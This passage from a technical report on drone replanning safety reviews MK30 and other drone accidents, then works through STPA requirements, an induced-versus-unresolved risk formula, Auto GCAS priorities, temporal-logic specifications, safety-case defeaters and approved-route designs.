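| Two MK30s, Tolleson, Arizona, October 2025 | Hit a crane | Failure to replan, for reasons not known |
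| MK30, Waco, Texas, November 2025 | Hit a cable, then landed | Not known; the contingency landing seems to have worked |
| MK30, Richardson, Texas, February 2026 | Hit an apartment building | Sensing fault on Amazon's account; otherwise not known |
| MK30, Huntington Woods, Michigan, November 2026 | Hit a cable and came down on a garage | Not known |
| Pyka Pelican Cargo, Summit Point | Hit a tree that was missing from the plan | Bad original route |

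No public account describes any of these aircraft computing a new route to its destination before the accident. The cases therefore provide evidence about contingency actions and failures to replan, but almost none about strategic replanning.

### Contingency actions that ended in an accident

In the February 2025 test, Amazon staff set up the conflict to try out the safe contingent landing during the climb after a delivery. They put a cart in the delivery area and flew a second drone above the hovering MK30. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the MK30 detected the drone, descended, struck the cart and came to rest beside it. It then made an unplanned second climb, began to oscillate and crashed.

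The NTSB found that the probable cause was the drone's failure to stay clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control. Amazon reported no earlier mechanical fault. The account of the flight comes from Amazon, and no NTSB investigator travelled to the site. The agency does not state whether the software had detected the cart, so it is unclear whether the sensing failed or the software prioritized avoiding the other drone above it rather than the cart below.

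If the MK30 had climbed as planned, it might have hit the other drone, so the descent may only have replaced one danger with another. Compared with continuing to hover, though, the contingency descent caused the accident, because a hovering MK30 would probably have hit nothing. An employee was piloting the other drone and could keep it clear.

In the Beeville accident, the software took three contingency actions in a row. The aircraft, a Boeing CV2, was an experimental cargo drone with 12 motors and a maximum weight of 1,200 pounds. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, a crosswind stronger than the team had allowed for caused heavy vibration in the navigation system, and the aircraft drifted sideways off its programmed path. The software turned it towards the nearest planned landing zone, a taxiway, but it kept drifting. The software ordered an immediate landing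 when the aircraft reached the inner of two geofences (virtual boundaries). The aircraft reached the outer geofence before it could land, and the software cut power to all the motors.

The power cut worked as designed, damaging the aircraft but keeping it inside the test area. The accident began with the wind and the navigation trouble, so it is better described as a control fault than a bad replan, but the contingency plan was also flawed. Boeing concluded that the landing zone was too close to the geofences for the aircraft to manoeuvre in such a wind, that the team had done too little testing in strong crosswinds, and that it could not measure the wind well enough during flights. About 45 earlier flights, none longer than four minutes, had not exposed the problem. The fallback failed because of the same wind that had made it necessary, and any fallback that depends on the same assumptions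 as the original route can fail in this way.

Amazon's earlier drone, the MK27-2, crashed at Pendleton in November 2023. It had made a practice delivery and was climbing away when a low-voltage alert triggered an urgent landing, according to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 347993*. The battery then ran too low to power the propellers, and the drone fell. Landing was probably the right response, since flying back would have taken more energy. But the alert threshold may have been too low, so that the landing started too late, or the battery may have failed too fast for any threshold to help.

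### A crane in Arizona and a tree at Summit Point

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, nine minutes apart. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes NTSB records, gives the timeline. The crane arrived at 05:30. At about 06:58, Amazon's ground crew made the first of its two daily rooftop scans and found no obstructions. Workers erected the crane between 07:30 and 08:00, and the first drone struck it at 09:49 in calm, clear weather.

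By then the crane had stood for almost two hours, and the next scan was not due until about midday. On that schedule, an obstacle that goes up just after the morning scan can stand for about five hours before anyone looks again. The crane was on site but not yet erected during the morning scan, so a crew looking only for existing obstructions would have had no reason to report it.

The first drone's last recorded position was about 150 feet west of the crane. It was heading east at its planned height of about 200 feet, and the track shows no attempt to avoid anything. The drone failed to replan, but the reason is not yet known. The sensors may have missed the boom, or the software may have detected it too late. The NTSB has published the facts of the case but no probable cause.

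Amazon completed its own review within a day and found no issue with the drones or their technology, according to Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*. Amazon also added visual inspections to look for cranes. If Amazon is right, two drones that were working as designed flew into a crane in daylight.

The second collision is harder to excuse because that drone left the delivery centre at 09:56:25, more than seven minutes after the first drone's data stopped (NTSB Reports, 2025). Nobody held it back, whatever information Amazon's staff and systems had about the loss of the first drone. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, told the FAA that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes seemed to indicate a systemic problem.

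The second drone descended from about 200 feet to 60 feet in the four seconds before contact was lost. *Flying* notes that it is unclear whether this happened before or after the impact. A descent before the impact would suggest that the drone tried and failed to avoid the crane, which would change the classification. A fall after the impact is more likely, because an object in free fall covers that height in about three seconds and the eastbound drone's last position was about 160 feet east of the crane. Some doubt remains because the drone may have hit the crane's boom well away from its base.

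The Pelican Cargo, an uncrewed aircraft made by Pyka, hit a tree while descending to land at Summit Point. Its route was unsafe from the start. According to NTSB Reports (2026), the tree was about 15 feet taller than its neighbours, and the operator had missed it in pre-flight planning. The NTSB gave the incorrect obstacle height as the probable cause.

The approval assumptions $A_0$ were already false when Pyka's operator planned the flight. At Tolleson they appear to have been true at 06:58 and false by 08:00. Better surveying would have corrected the Pyka error. Avoiding the Tolleson error required either more frequent surveys or an aircraft that could respond to the crane. Pyka's Pelican carried no lidar (laser ranging) or similar sensor, so it could not detect the tree and break off the landing.

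### Wrong readings of height and position

On 16 December 2024, an Amazon MK30 drone on a test flight at Pendleton cut power to its six propellers at 217 feet. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, faulty lidar readings made the software register a landing and shut down the propellers. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB record for that day, gives the probable cause as an incorrect altitude indication resulting from a recent software update.

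The published accounts differ on the weather. Bloomberg reported that the update had made the lidar easier for rain to confuse. Flying cites the NTSB's final report, which records no rain in the area that day. Both accounts link the accident to the software update, so it is classified as a sensing fault whether or not it was raining.

The role of backup sensors is also disputed. The earlier MK27 had squat switches, two metal prongs underneath that were pressed in when the drone touched the ground, but the MK30 has none. Futurism's *Droning On* reports that Amazon called Bloomberg's report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that another system would have prevented the crashes. A squat switch would have read "not landed" at 217 feet whatever the lidar showed, but it would have kept the propellers running only if the software required both sensors to indicate a landing before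 stopping them.

These accidents show how much damage one false input can do when it triggers an action the aircraft cannot reverse. They were not bad replans, because neither drone adopted a new trajectory.

The Richardson accident may also have begun with a wrong reading. On 4 February 2026, an MK30 had just delivered a package in a small open area in front of an apartment building. City manager Don Magner said the drone apparently struck the gutter as it climbed (Magill 2026, *Amazon Prime Air Adjusts Course After Richardson Setbacks*). It fell within several feet of a sidewalk. Amazon told the city council that the size of the building had interfered with the drone's GPS. Magner pointed to the confined space and asked people to wait for the FAA's findings.

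The two explanations are compatible. A tall building can block or reflect satellite signals, and with less clearance, a smaller position error is enough to make the drone hit a wall. Amazon responded by removing larger multifamily buildings from the service. In an early statement, Amazon said the drone was in vertical flight but did not mention a safe contingent landing, as Flying's *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas* (2026) points out. Nothing published so far suggests that replanning played any part.

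### Two cable strikes

On 18 November 2025 in Waco, an Amazon MK30 drone climbing away from a delivery caught a propeller in an overhead internet cable. Amazon said "This was not a crash" and that the drone then performed a safe contingent landing as designed. The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable* describes video in which the motors shut down and the drone makes a controlled descent. The order of events is unclear, because a drone in vertical flight cannot control its descent with every motor off. The FAA opened an investigation, but the NTSB did not.

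Amazon compares the procedure to an airliner diverting because of weather, according to the Washington Examiner's *FAA investigating Amazon after drone cuts internet cable*. The comparison is generous, since an airliner diverts to a surveyed runway, while the MK30 picks its landing spot from whatever its sensors find below. The landing at Waco still seems to have prevented something worse. Nobody was hurt, and the drone had only minor damage.

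A year later, on 20 November 2026, an MK30 in Huntington Woods struck a fibre-optic cable as it climbed from a back garden, and lost a propeller. CNN reported that witness video shows it wobbling out of control before it came down on a neighbour's garage. According to the FAA's preliminary report, quoted by Mint, the drone became entangled in power lines. Amazon said that it "landed on a resident's garage". No public account shows whether the software attempted a contingent landing. Three days after the accident, the NTSB had not decided whether to investigate.

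Amazon advertises that the MK30 can avoid obstacles missing from satellite imagery, such as clotheslines. Michael Healander, whose company Airspace Link coordinates drone traffic, told WXYZ that some low-altitude locations are not mapped well enough (*Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*). He thought the remedy was probably more onboard detection.

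At Waco, Richardson and Huntington Woods, the drone descended without hitting anything, then struck something as it climbed. A climb back along the same line should have been clear, so each drone had probably either moved sideways while it was low or followed a different planned line up. The customer in Huntington Woods recalled seeing the drone under the wire before it rose. Investigators would need the flight logs to tell whether a drone had drifted sideways, which would be a control or position fault, or had followed a planned climb through a cable, which would be a planning fault.

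### Why the cases give no failure rate

Suppose an operator's aircraft replan $n$ times in a year, and $k$ of those replans cause an accident that the old route would have avoided. The induced risk per replan is $k/n$. Public reports describe a few accidents that might count toward $k$, but they do not give $n$, because operators rarely publish replans that ended well. They also do not count the accidents that replanning prevented.

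Amazon's figure of nearly 6,000 deliveries a day is a count of flights, not contingent landings, so it can't be used to work out how often those landings go wrong. If one delivery in 1,000 led to a contingent landing, there would be about 2,190 such landings a year. If one in 100,000 did, there would be about 22. One bad landing a year would be a rare failure among 2,190 but an alarming one among 22.

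Reporting rules also keep some cases out of the record. The FAA told WXYZ that operators must report a serious injury or more than $500 of property damage, not counting the drone. An operator therefore doesn't have to report a needless diversion that wrecks the drone in an empty field. The NTSB investigated test crashes that damaged only the drone, but it did not investigate Waco, which it treated as a "non-action event". WXYZ's sources also describe an earlier MK30 emergency in Michigan, which Amazon has not confirmed.

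Even a published case can be hard to find. The NTSB coded the cart collision under "Aircraft control - Pilot" and "Ground equipment", although the descent was automatic. A search of its findings for planning software would miss this case, which is the closest match to the hazard. The number of Amazon cases also doesn't show how the MK30 compares with other drones, because it partly reflects how much attention Amazon attracts.

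### What a flight log must contain

After an accident, an investigator needs to know which path the aircraft was following and, if it had replanned, whether the path it left would have been safer. To find out, the investigator extends the old trajectory from the moment the aircraft committed to the new one, then checks both trajectories against the actual obstacles, weather and traffic. The two results show which of the four outcomes of a replan occurred.

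If the aircraft never left its approved route, the investigator compares that route with the data available at approval. This comparison shows whether there was already an error at approval, as at Summit Point, or a later change, as at Tolleson. If the aircraft was not on any planned path, the cause lies in its control, its position fix or the wind.

For any of this to work, the log has to preserve the approved route and every later trajectory, not only the latest baseline.

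| Record | Question it answers | Case where it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Approved route, with the source and date of the data behind it | Was the route wrong at approval, or did the world change? | Summit Point, Tolleson |
| Raw sensor data and every detected obstacle, including those the software discarded | Did the sensors miss the obstacle, or did the software fail to act on it? | Tolleson, both cable strikes |
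| Each trigger, with its source and its times of observation and receipt | What set off the change, and was it true? | The cart collision |
| Every trajectory adopted or replaced, with its check results and time of commitment | Would the old path have been safer? | The cart collision |
| Position and height from each sensor separately, and the combined estimate | Was the aircraft where its software placed it? | Richardson, December 2024 |
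| Wind estimate, remaining energy and motor commands | Could the aircraft fly the path it was given? | Beeville, the MK27-2 |
| Active flight mode and the source of each command | Which function, or which person, was steering? | Huntington Woods |

The log also has to cover the last second before impact. At the MK30's top cruising speed of 73 mph, the first Tolleson drone would have covered the 150 feet between its last recorded position and the crane in 1.4 seconds. A late detection or an attempt to brake could fall within that gap. Ten position records a second would be about 3 metres apart at that speed. The crane operator put the impacts at 150 to 165 feet, well below the drone's last recorded height, so either his estimate was off or the drone descended after that record. Both batteries broke loose, which suggests that a recorder needs its own power supply.

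Investigators need additional records when the hazard was moving. They can measure a crane after the accident, but not the path of a drone that has flown past. To judge whether the MK30 in the cart test should have kept hovering, they would need the other drone's log, with the two drones' clocks synchronized.

Operators can run the same comparison on flights that ended normally. For each replan, they can check whether the old route was clear and how close the new one brought the aircraft to hitting an obstacle or running out of battery. These checks supply the missing $n$ and identify replans that replaced a safe route with an unsafe one but did not lead to an accident.

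## Rating the hazard and writing the safety requirements

An aircraft gives up its old route only when it commits to a new trajectory. Most faults earlier in the loop, such as a false crane report or an interrupted search, cause harm only if they lead the aircraft to commit wrongly or not to commit at all. A safety analysis can therefore start from the act of committing. The analyst has to establish when committing would be dangerous, what requirement would prevent each case, and how often each case is likely to occur. These frequencies determine whether the aircraft is safer with a replanner than without one.

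### Analysing the decision to commit

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in how the parts of a system control one another. It covers design errors and bad interactions as well as broken components, so it suits a replanner, which can produce an unsafe route even when every component works.

The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as injury to someone on the ground, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as flying too close to an obstacle. The analyst then draws a diagram showing which part commands which and what information comes back. In the delivery multirotor, the replanner commands the autopilot and receives the aircraft's position, battery state and world model in return.

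The analyst then asks when each command would be unsafe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) lists four ways this can happen. A controller can give a command in the wrong situation, fail to give it when needed, give it too early or too late, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. For the command "commit to a new trajectory", these four cases lead to the following requirements.

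| How the action is unsafe | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft commits when it should not | The crane report is false, and the detour crosses a school playground | The aircraft shall commit only to a candidate that passes, on current data, every safety check applied to the approved route |
| It does not commit when it should | The crane is real, but the search finds no detour | If the software predicts danger and no candidate has passed, the aircraft shall start its fallback while the fallback can still work |
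| It commits too early | The drone takes a detour before the traffic check has finished | The aircraft shall not commit until every check has returned a result |
| It commits too late | The detour starts with a turn that the drone has already passed | Every candidate shall have an expiry time, after which the aircraft shall reject it |
| It stops too soon | The crane leaves the sensor's view, and the drone turns back towards its old line | The aircraft shall stay on the new trajectory until it is past the hazard, unless another trajectory passes the checks or tactical avoidance takes over |

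Both timing errors occurred in NASA's helicopter test, when speed changes went unchecked and a route was accepted after its first turn was due. The last row needs some interpretation because committing to a new trajectory takes only an instant. Here, stopping too soon means that the aircraft stops following the new trajectory too soon.

The first two requirements are in tension, because a stricter check also rejects more good detours. The fallback in the second row limits the harm when this happens, but an unplanned landing has its own dangers.

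After listing the unsafe commands, the analyst works out how each could happen. The drone might commit to a route over a playground because the replanner has no population data, because its data describes the area at night, or because its cost function lets a shorter flight outweigh the risk to people below. Each cause needs a different fix, and the designer could not work out which one from a requirement that only forbids the outcome.

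### An STPA of a neural-network autopilot

Hobbs and colleagues describe their study as the first STPA of a neural-network controller under *run-time assurance*, a design in which a trusted monitor watches an untrusted function in flight and intervenes when a limit is near. They analysed a hypothetical flight test, so the study provides requirements but no evidence of how well they work in the air. In the test, a neural network would steer a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. A filter would alter the network's commands just enough to keep the wingman clear of the lead aircraft and inside a geofence. A separate monitor would watch flight limits such as airspeed, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time.

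Working through the commands, the team found that the design needed six more signals, including status reports to the crew and data for the flight recorder. The team also realized that the crew might have to set a new geofence in mid-flight, when the aircraft could already be too close to the new boundary to avoid crossing it. The crew's interface therefore has to check that the filter can still keep the aircraft inside the boundary before sending the boundary to the filter. A delivery drone faces the same problem when a newly closed area appears just ahead of it.

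The filter also does not model jet wash, the disturbed air behind the lead aircraft. While avoiding a collision, it could send the wingman into that air and cause a loss of control. This is the same kind of induced risk as a detour over a playground, where the software avoids a modeled danger by flying into an unmodeled one. Hobbs and colleagues leave the safety pilot to handle jet wash.

Their requirements for the filter fall into four groups. It must correct commands that would break separation or take the aircraft out of the approved airspace, keep its own manoeuvres within the limits of the aircraft and pilot, intervene only when necessary, and have a contingency plan for its own failure. They also say that designers should set acceptable rates for missed detections and false alarms, but do not propose values.

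The detailed tables, labelled work in progress, cover unsafe, late and missing commands from the filter. They lack rows for interventions that start too early or end too soon, and a replanner needs both rows. Many of the requirements also end with an alert to the safety pilot or a handover of control. An uncrewed aircraft needs an automatic response in place of each alert or handover, because a remote pilot can hardly help when the multirotor has 1.5 seconds to start braking.

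### Measuring induced and unresolved risk

STPA identifies dangerous commitments but does not estimate how common they are. Studies of airborne collision avoidance offer a way to measure this. They simulate a large number of encounters between aircraft, once without the avoidance system and once with it, and compare the results:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{collision with the system})}{P(\text{collision without the system})}.$$

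A ratio below 1 means the system reduces the overall risk. These studies usually count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within a set distance of each other, because actual collisions are rare even in simulation.

A collision is unresolved if it happens in both runs of an encounter, with and without the system, and induced if it happens only with the system on. Suppose a set of encounters produces 1,000 collisions without a system. With the system on, 80 of those remain and 20 new ones appear, which gives a risk ratio of 0.10. A system with 20 unresolved and 80 induced collisions has the same ratio, but it causes four fifths of the remaining collisions. A published ratio therefore needs to be broken down into unresolved and induced collisions.

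Regulators already use such simulations. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2022) supplied modelling and simulation results for the FAA's safety assessment and equipment standard for detect and avoid. The risk ratio may also come to be used for hazards other than collisions between aircraft. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a report for the FAA, proposes a way to certify automatic terrain avoidance for light aeroplanes. It would take the acceptable residual risk ratio from existing guidance for two systems that prevent collisions between aircraft, TCAS II and the newer ACAS Xa.

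A replanner needs a wider set of test cases than a collision-avoidance system. Encounter simulations concentrate on aircraft already close to each other, but a replanner runs on every flight, and most flights are in no danger. Most unneeded replans therefore happen on flights that these simulations leave out.

### When a replanner makes flights safer

The comparison with and without a replanner needs four probabilities. Call a route unsafe if flying it to the end would cause an accident, and let

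- $p$ be the chance that the old route is unsafe,
- $d$ the chance that the software detects this and replans,
- $f$ the chance that it replans although the old route is safe, and
- $q$ the chance that a new route is unsafe.

Without a replanner, the risk per flight is $p$. With one, an accident can happen in three ways. The old route is unsafe and the software misses the danger, with probability $p(1-d)$. The software detects the danger but picks another unsafe route, with probability $pdq$. Or the old route is safe and the software replaces it with an unsafe one, with probability $(1-p)fq$. The total is

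$$R = p(1-d) + pdq + (1-p)fq.$$

The first two terms are unresolved risk and the last is induced risk. As an illustration, take $p = 0.001$, $d = 0.95$, $f = 0.02$ and $q = 0.01$.

| What happens | Accidents per million flights |
|---|---|
| No replanner | 1,000 |
| With replanner: danger missed | 50 |
| With replanner: one unsafe route exchanged for another | 9.5 |
| With replanner: safe route given up for an unsafe one | 199.8 |
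| With replanner: total | 259.3 |

The replanner cuts the risk from 0.001 to about 0.00026, a risk ratio of 0.26. About 77% of the remaining risk is induced. A study limited to flights with an unsafe old route would count only the 59.5 unresolved accidents, so it would report a ratio of 0.06 and miss most of the remaining risk.

The replanner helps as long as $R < p$, which rearranges to

$$f < \frac{p\,d\,(1-q)}{(1-p)\,q}.$$

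With the example values, the replanner makes flights less safe overall if more than about 9.4% of flights on safe routes include an unneeded replan.

The limit is nearly proportional to $p$, so it falls as the approved routes get safer. If only one approved route in 10,000 is unsafe, the limit drops to 0.94%. The same replanner, still replanning needlessly on 2% of flights, would then roughly double the risk. An operator that improves its surveys may therefore have to make its replanner replan less readily.

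The formula also helps show which improvements would reduce risk most. In the example, perfect detection would cut the remaining risk by only 19%, while halving the number of unneeded replans would cut it by 39%. Making the detector more sensitive often raises both $d$ and $f$, so raising $d$ from 95% to 99% is worthwhile here only if $f$ rises by less than 0.4 percentage points.

#### What the formula leaves out

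The most important simplification is that $q$ has the same value for needed and unneeded replans. In reality, an unneeded replan often means that the world model is wrong, and the same error can mislead the search and the acceptance check. A spoofed position that makes a clear route look blocked can also make a blocked detour look clear. On the other hand, an unneeded replan may take place in open air with plenty of room, while a needed one has to get round a real obstacle in little time. With separate values $q_n$ for needed and $q_u$ for unneeded replans, the risk becomes

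$$R = p(1-d) + pdq_n + (1-p)fq_u.$$

If $q_n$ stays at 1% and the other values are unchanged, the replanner stops helping once $q_u$ exceeds about 4.7%. An average measured mostly on needed replans could hide this, so tests that estimate $q$ should report $q_n$ and $q_u$ separately.

The formula also allows only one replan per flight and treats all accidents as equally serious, although a drone that lands hard on an empty roof does far less harm than one that hits a pedestrian. It has no term for a fallback, so a danger that the software detects but cannot route around counts as missed even if the drone brakes in time. It also assumes that $p$ stays the same after the operator installs the replanner. If ground crews survey less carefully because the drone can avoid cranes by itself, $p$ will rise. In the example, approved routes would have to become unsafe more than 13 times as often to cancel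 the replanner's benefit.

### How Auto GCAS ranks its requirements

When most of the remaining risk is induced by the safety system itself, it makes sense to put doing no harm ahead of preventing every accident. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force introduced on F-16 fighters in 2014, follows this order of priorities. It predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a terrain map and, if a crash is imminent, takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

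In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds before Auto GCAS recovered it (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). By 2023 the system had been credited with saving 13 pilots, according to Hobbs and Li (2023) in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*. They list its top requirements, in order, as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", which ranks the system's purpose, preventing collisions, last.

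*The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL project's guide to open-source versions for other aircraft, explains that the system switches itself off if the software cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, because a recovery manoeuvre could then fly it into the ground. If the system interferes too often, pilots will switch it off themselves and lose its protection. Hobbs and Li cite a study in which one pilot thought a single mistake would probably be enough to make pilots do this.

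The requirement to do no harm also applies to the recovery manoeuvre. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) includes stall protection during the manoeuvre in this requirement, and finds that published research has concentrated mainly on avoiding nuisance activations.

Civil versions would have to meet the same two demands. LeClair and colleagues want regulators to make sure that unsafe behaviour is very unlikely and nuisance activations are limited. The experimental system behind their proposal caused few nuisance activations in 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours. That is encouraging, but even 61.3 hours with no harmful activations would only show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is below about one in 20 hours.

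A replanner can use this ranking, but it needs a different rule for uncertain cases. When Auto GCAS does nothing, a pilot is usually still flying the aircraft and can see the mountain, whereas a drone whose replanner does nothing continues along a route that may lead into a crane. "If unsure, do nothing" should therefore become "if unsure, do not commit, and start the fallback if the current route looks unsafe".

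Checking for harm is also harder with replanning, because the software may choose a path that nobody has examined before. Auto GCAS on a fighter has one manoeuvre, and the versions for slower aircraft have at least three: a straight climb and a climbing turn to either side. Engineers can study each of these in advance. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes newer work that extends automatic avoidance to several aircraft at once and to fixed areas such as no-fly zones and bad weather. Each addition brings automatic avoidance closer to replanning.

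### One requirement in words and in logic

Requirements in ordinary English tend to contain words such as "promptly" that two engineers may read differently. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues recommend formal specification because it gives users, designers, programmers and testers the same unambiguous statement. Take the second requirement in the STPA table, with numbers for the multirotor:

*Whenever the software predicts that the current trajectory will pass within 10 m of an obstacle, the aircraft shall, within 0.8 seconds, either commit to a trajectory that has passed the acceptance check or start its fallback.*

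In metric temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time limits, this becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\Bigl(\text{unsafe} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,\,0.8]}\bigl((\text{commit} \land \text{passed}) \lor \text{fallback}\bigr)\Bigr).$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment of the flight", and $\mathbf{F}_{[0,\,0.8]}$ means "at some moment within the next 0.8 seconds". The arrow means "implies", $\land$ means "and", and $\lor$ means "or".

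The multirotor's sensors have a range of 60 m. Braking takes 37.5 m and the required gap is 10 m, which leaves 12.5 m for the decision, so the deadline is 0.83 seconds at 15 m/s. In a 3 m/s tailwind, braking and the gap together take 64 m, which is more than the sensor range, so no deadline is short enough. The drone has to fly more slowly downwind, which someone reading only the English wording of the requirement might not notice.

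The calculation also shows why "stay at least 10 m from every obstacle" is too weak a requirement on its own. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues distinguish states that satisfy a constraint now from states in which the aircraft can keep satisfying it. The multirotor flying at full speed 30 m from the crane satisfies the 10 m rule, but braking can no longer prevent a collision.

Checking which bad designs satisfy a formula is a good way to find what it leaves out. A drone that never detects the crane satisfies this one, because "unsafe" is the software's own prediction. So does a drone that begins to brake and then speeds up again, since the formula requires only that the fallback start. A drone that makes unneeded detours all day satisfies it too. The first requirement in the STPA table rules out detours that fail the check:

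$$\mathbf{G}(\text{commit} \rightarrow \text{passed}).$$

A drone whose replanner is switched off satisfies that formula, so the safety requirements need both formulas. They also need numerical limits on missed dangers and unneeded replans, which neither formula contains. Engineers can use the formulas to generate software that monitors the flight, but the monitor won't check anything the formulas leave out.

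### A short safety argument and what could undo it

A *safety case*, or assurance case, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. A *defeater* is an objection that would weaken or invalidate the argument. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) phrase defeaters as "unless" clauses in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*. For example, a small drone's battery charge is sufficient for the flight, unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated.

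For the multirotor, the main claim might be that a delivery flight is less likely to end in an accident with the replanner than without it. The context is parcel delivery over one city, in winds up to a stated limit. The argument applies the risk formula to four supporting claims.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.1% of approved routes are unsafe by the time the drone flies them | Comparison of past routes with later surveys | Unless surveys have improved since then |
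| The software detects at least 95% of these | Test flights towards known obstacles | Unless the tests used large obstacles and no hoist ropes or cables |
| It replans unnecessarily on at most 2% of flights on safe routes | Flight logs | Unless the logs come from open suburbs, where satellite reception is good |
| At most 1% of new routes are unsafe | Simulated replans checked against true obstacle positions | Unless most of the simulated replans were needed ones |

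The first claim puts a lower bound on the risk of the approved routes. This looks odd in a safety case, but the comparison needs it because a replanner can only reduce risk that exists. The last defeater is the most damaging because a $q_u$ above 4.7% would reverse the conclusion even if every other claim held.

Defeaters can also concern the reasoning. Gohar and colleagues describe a hasty generalization in which someone concludes from two one-minute flights that a battery will last for eight minutes. Boeing's short test flights before the Beeville accident could have led to the same mistake. Another of their examples is false precision, such as calling a flight safe because the forecast gust is 17.9 m/s and the limit is 18 m/s. Their taxonomy has seven broad categories, but it draws on only six published safety arguments, so a designer who goes through the whole list may still miss a defeater.

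Some defeaters arise where one component depends on another. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues recommend writing down what each component assumes and what it guarantees. Suppose the acceptance check guarantees 10 m between the planned line and the crane's mapped position. If the drone's position is accurate to 3 m and the crane's to 2 m, the real distance is at least 5 m. If an attacker shifts the drone's computed position by 8 m, as in the earlier spoofing example, the guaranteed distance falls to zero even though the check worked correctly.

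A replan also changes the facts that the safety argument depends on. *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces* (Hunter, Gohar and colleagues, 2025) deals with a similar problem before take-off. It describes a general safety case with blanks for the pilot, drone, weather and mission, which software fills in for each request to enter controlled airspace. Part of the model alone has 288,202 possible combinations, too many to write a separate argument for each. If a drone's specifications do not mention rain, the software treats the drone as unable to fly in it. A replanner could apply the same rule in flight by treating a street as crowded when there is no population data for it.

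An operator must also track defeaters after the first flight. In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues propose a standard record with 16 criteria, including who raised the objection, where it applies, what risk remains after the remedy, and what event should reopen the question. For example, a new map supplier or a move from the suburbs to the city centre should reopen the question about unneeded replans. The team has tried the cards on two systems but has not yet studied how well other engineers can use them.

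## Limiting what a replan may change

The safety argument for a replanner has to cover every route it might produce, so limiting those routes makes the argument simpler. A designer can restrict the replanner to routes and landing sites that people approved before the flight, let it plan freely inside an approved volume of airspace, or leave it unrestricted. Looser limits give the aircraft more ways to avoid a hazard, but they also move checks from the ground, where engineers have hours and full survey data, to the aircraft, which has seconds.

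| Design | What the designer must verify | If no new route is safe | What the design cannot handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved alternates | Every route, site and connection before flight, and in flight that the chosen one is still clear | Brake, hover or land at an approved site within reach | An event that blocks every alternate |
| Free replanning in a volume | That the aircraft cannot leave the volume, and in flight that each new route inside it is safe | Brake, hover or land inside the volume | A danger as wide as the volume, or a landing site that lies outside it |
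| Unrestricted replanning | Each new route in full, during the flight | Land at a site chosen in flight | A danger missing from the world model, with no outer limit to contain the error |

### Only approved routes and landing sites

The argument for approved alternates is that the aircraft only selects from them and never generates a route itself. If no approved route crosses the school playground, a false report of a crane cannot send the multirotor over it, as long as the multirotor knows its position and stays on the route it selects.

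In *P-CAL*, Zhang, Gupta Chadha and colleagues tested a version of this idea in which software computes all the alternatives from a map before take-off. A main lane runs from start to goal, with other lanes alongside it and short connecting paths between them. Every lane ends at the goal, so the drone never has to search for a way there. In flight, the software marks the paths that the laser scanner shows are blocked and picks the remaining path with the lowest penalty. The penalty rises as a path gets closer to obstacles and, much less, with each change of lane.

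For a test on an inactive industrial site, the team generated 11 lanes and 1,785 connecting paths in 3.4 minutes. Checking and choosing among them in flight took less than 0.4 milliseconds at worst. On the same data, BIT*, an established planner that searches for a new path each time, needed about 200 milliseconds to find an acceptably smooth one. The drone avoided a canopy, a tree and a wire that were not on its map, and in a forest test it flew around artificial obstacles at 10 m/s. However, the software generates the smooth curves between lanes and connecting paths during the flight, using templates, so engineers have to approve the templates too, or the aircraft has to check each curve.

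Approving the pieces of a network separately does not approve every route through it. Suppose the multirotor has a main lane and a side lane, each divided into ten stretches, and can cross over at each of the nine boundaries between them. The engineers have 20 stretches and the crossings to survey, but these combine into $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ routes. For fixed obstacles, surveying the pieces is enough, because a route made of clear pieces is clear. Energy adds up along the route, so the engineers need a limit on the total. If stretch $i$ costs $a_i$ in the main lane and $b_i$ in the side lane, and each crossing adds at most $c$, no route costs more than

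$$E_{\max} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \max(a_i, b_i) + 9c.$$

If each stretch is 0.6 km in the main lane or 0.7 km in the side lane, and each crossing is 50 m, $E_{\max}$ is 7.45 units in still air, just within the battery's capacity of 8. In a 3 m/s headwind it rises to 9.3, although staying in the main lane would use only 7.5. The approval of all 1,024 routes therefore holds only up to a headwind of about 1 m/s, unless the software also checks the remaining energy before each change of lane.

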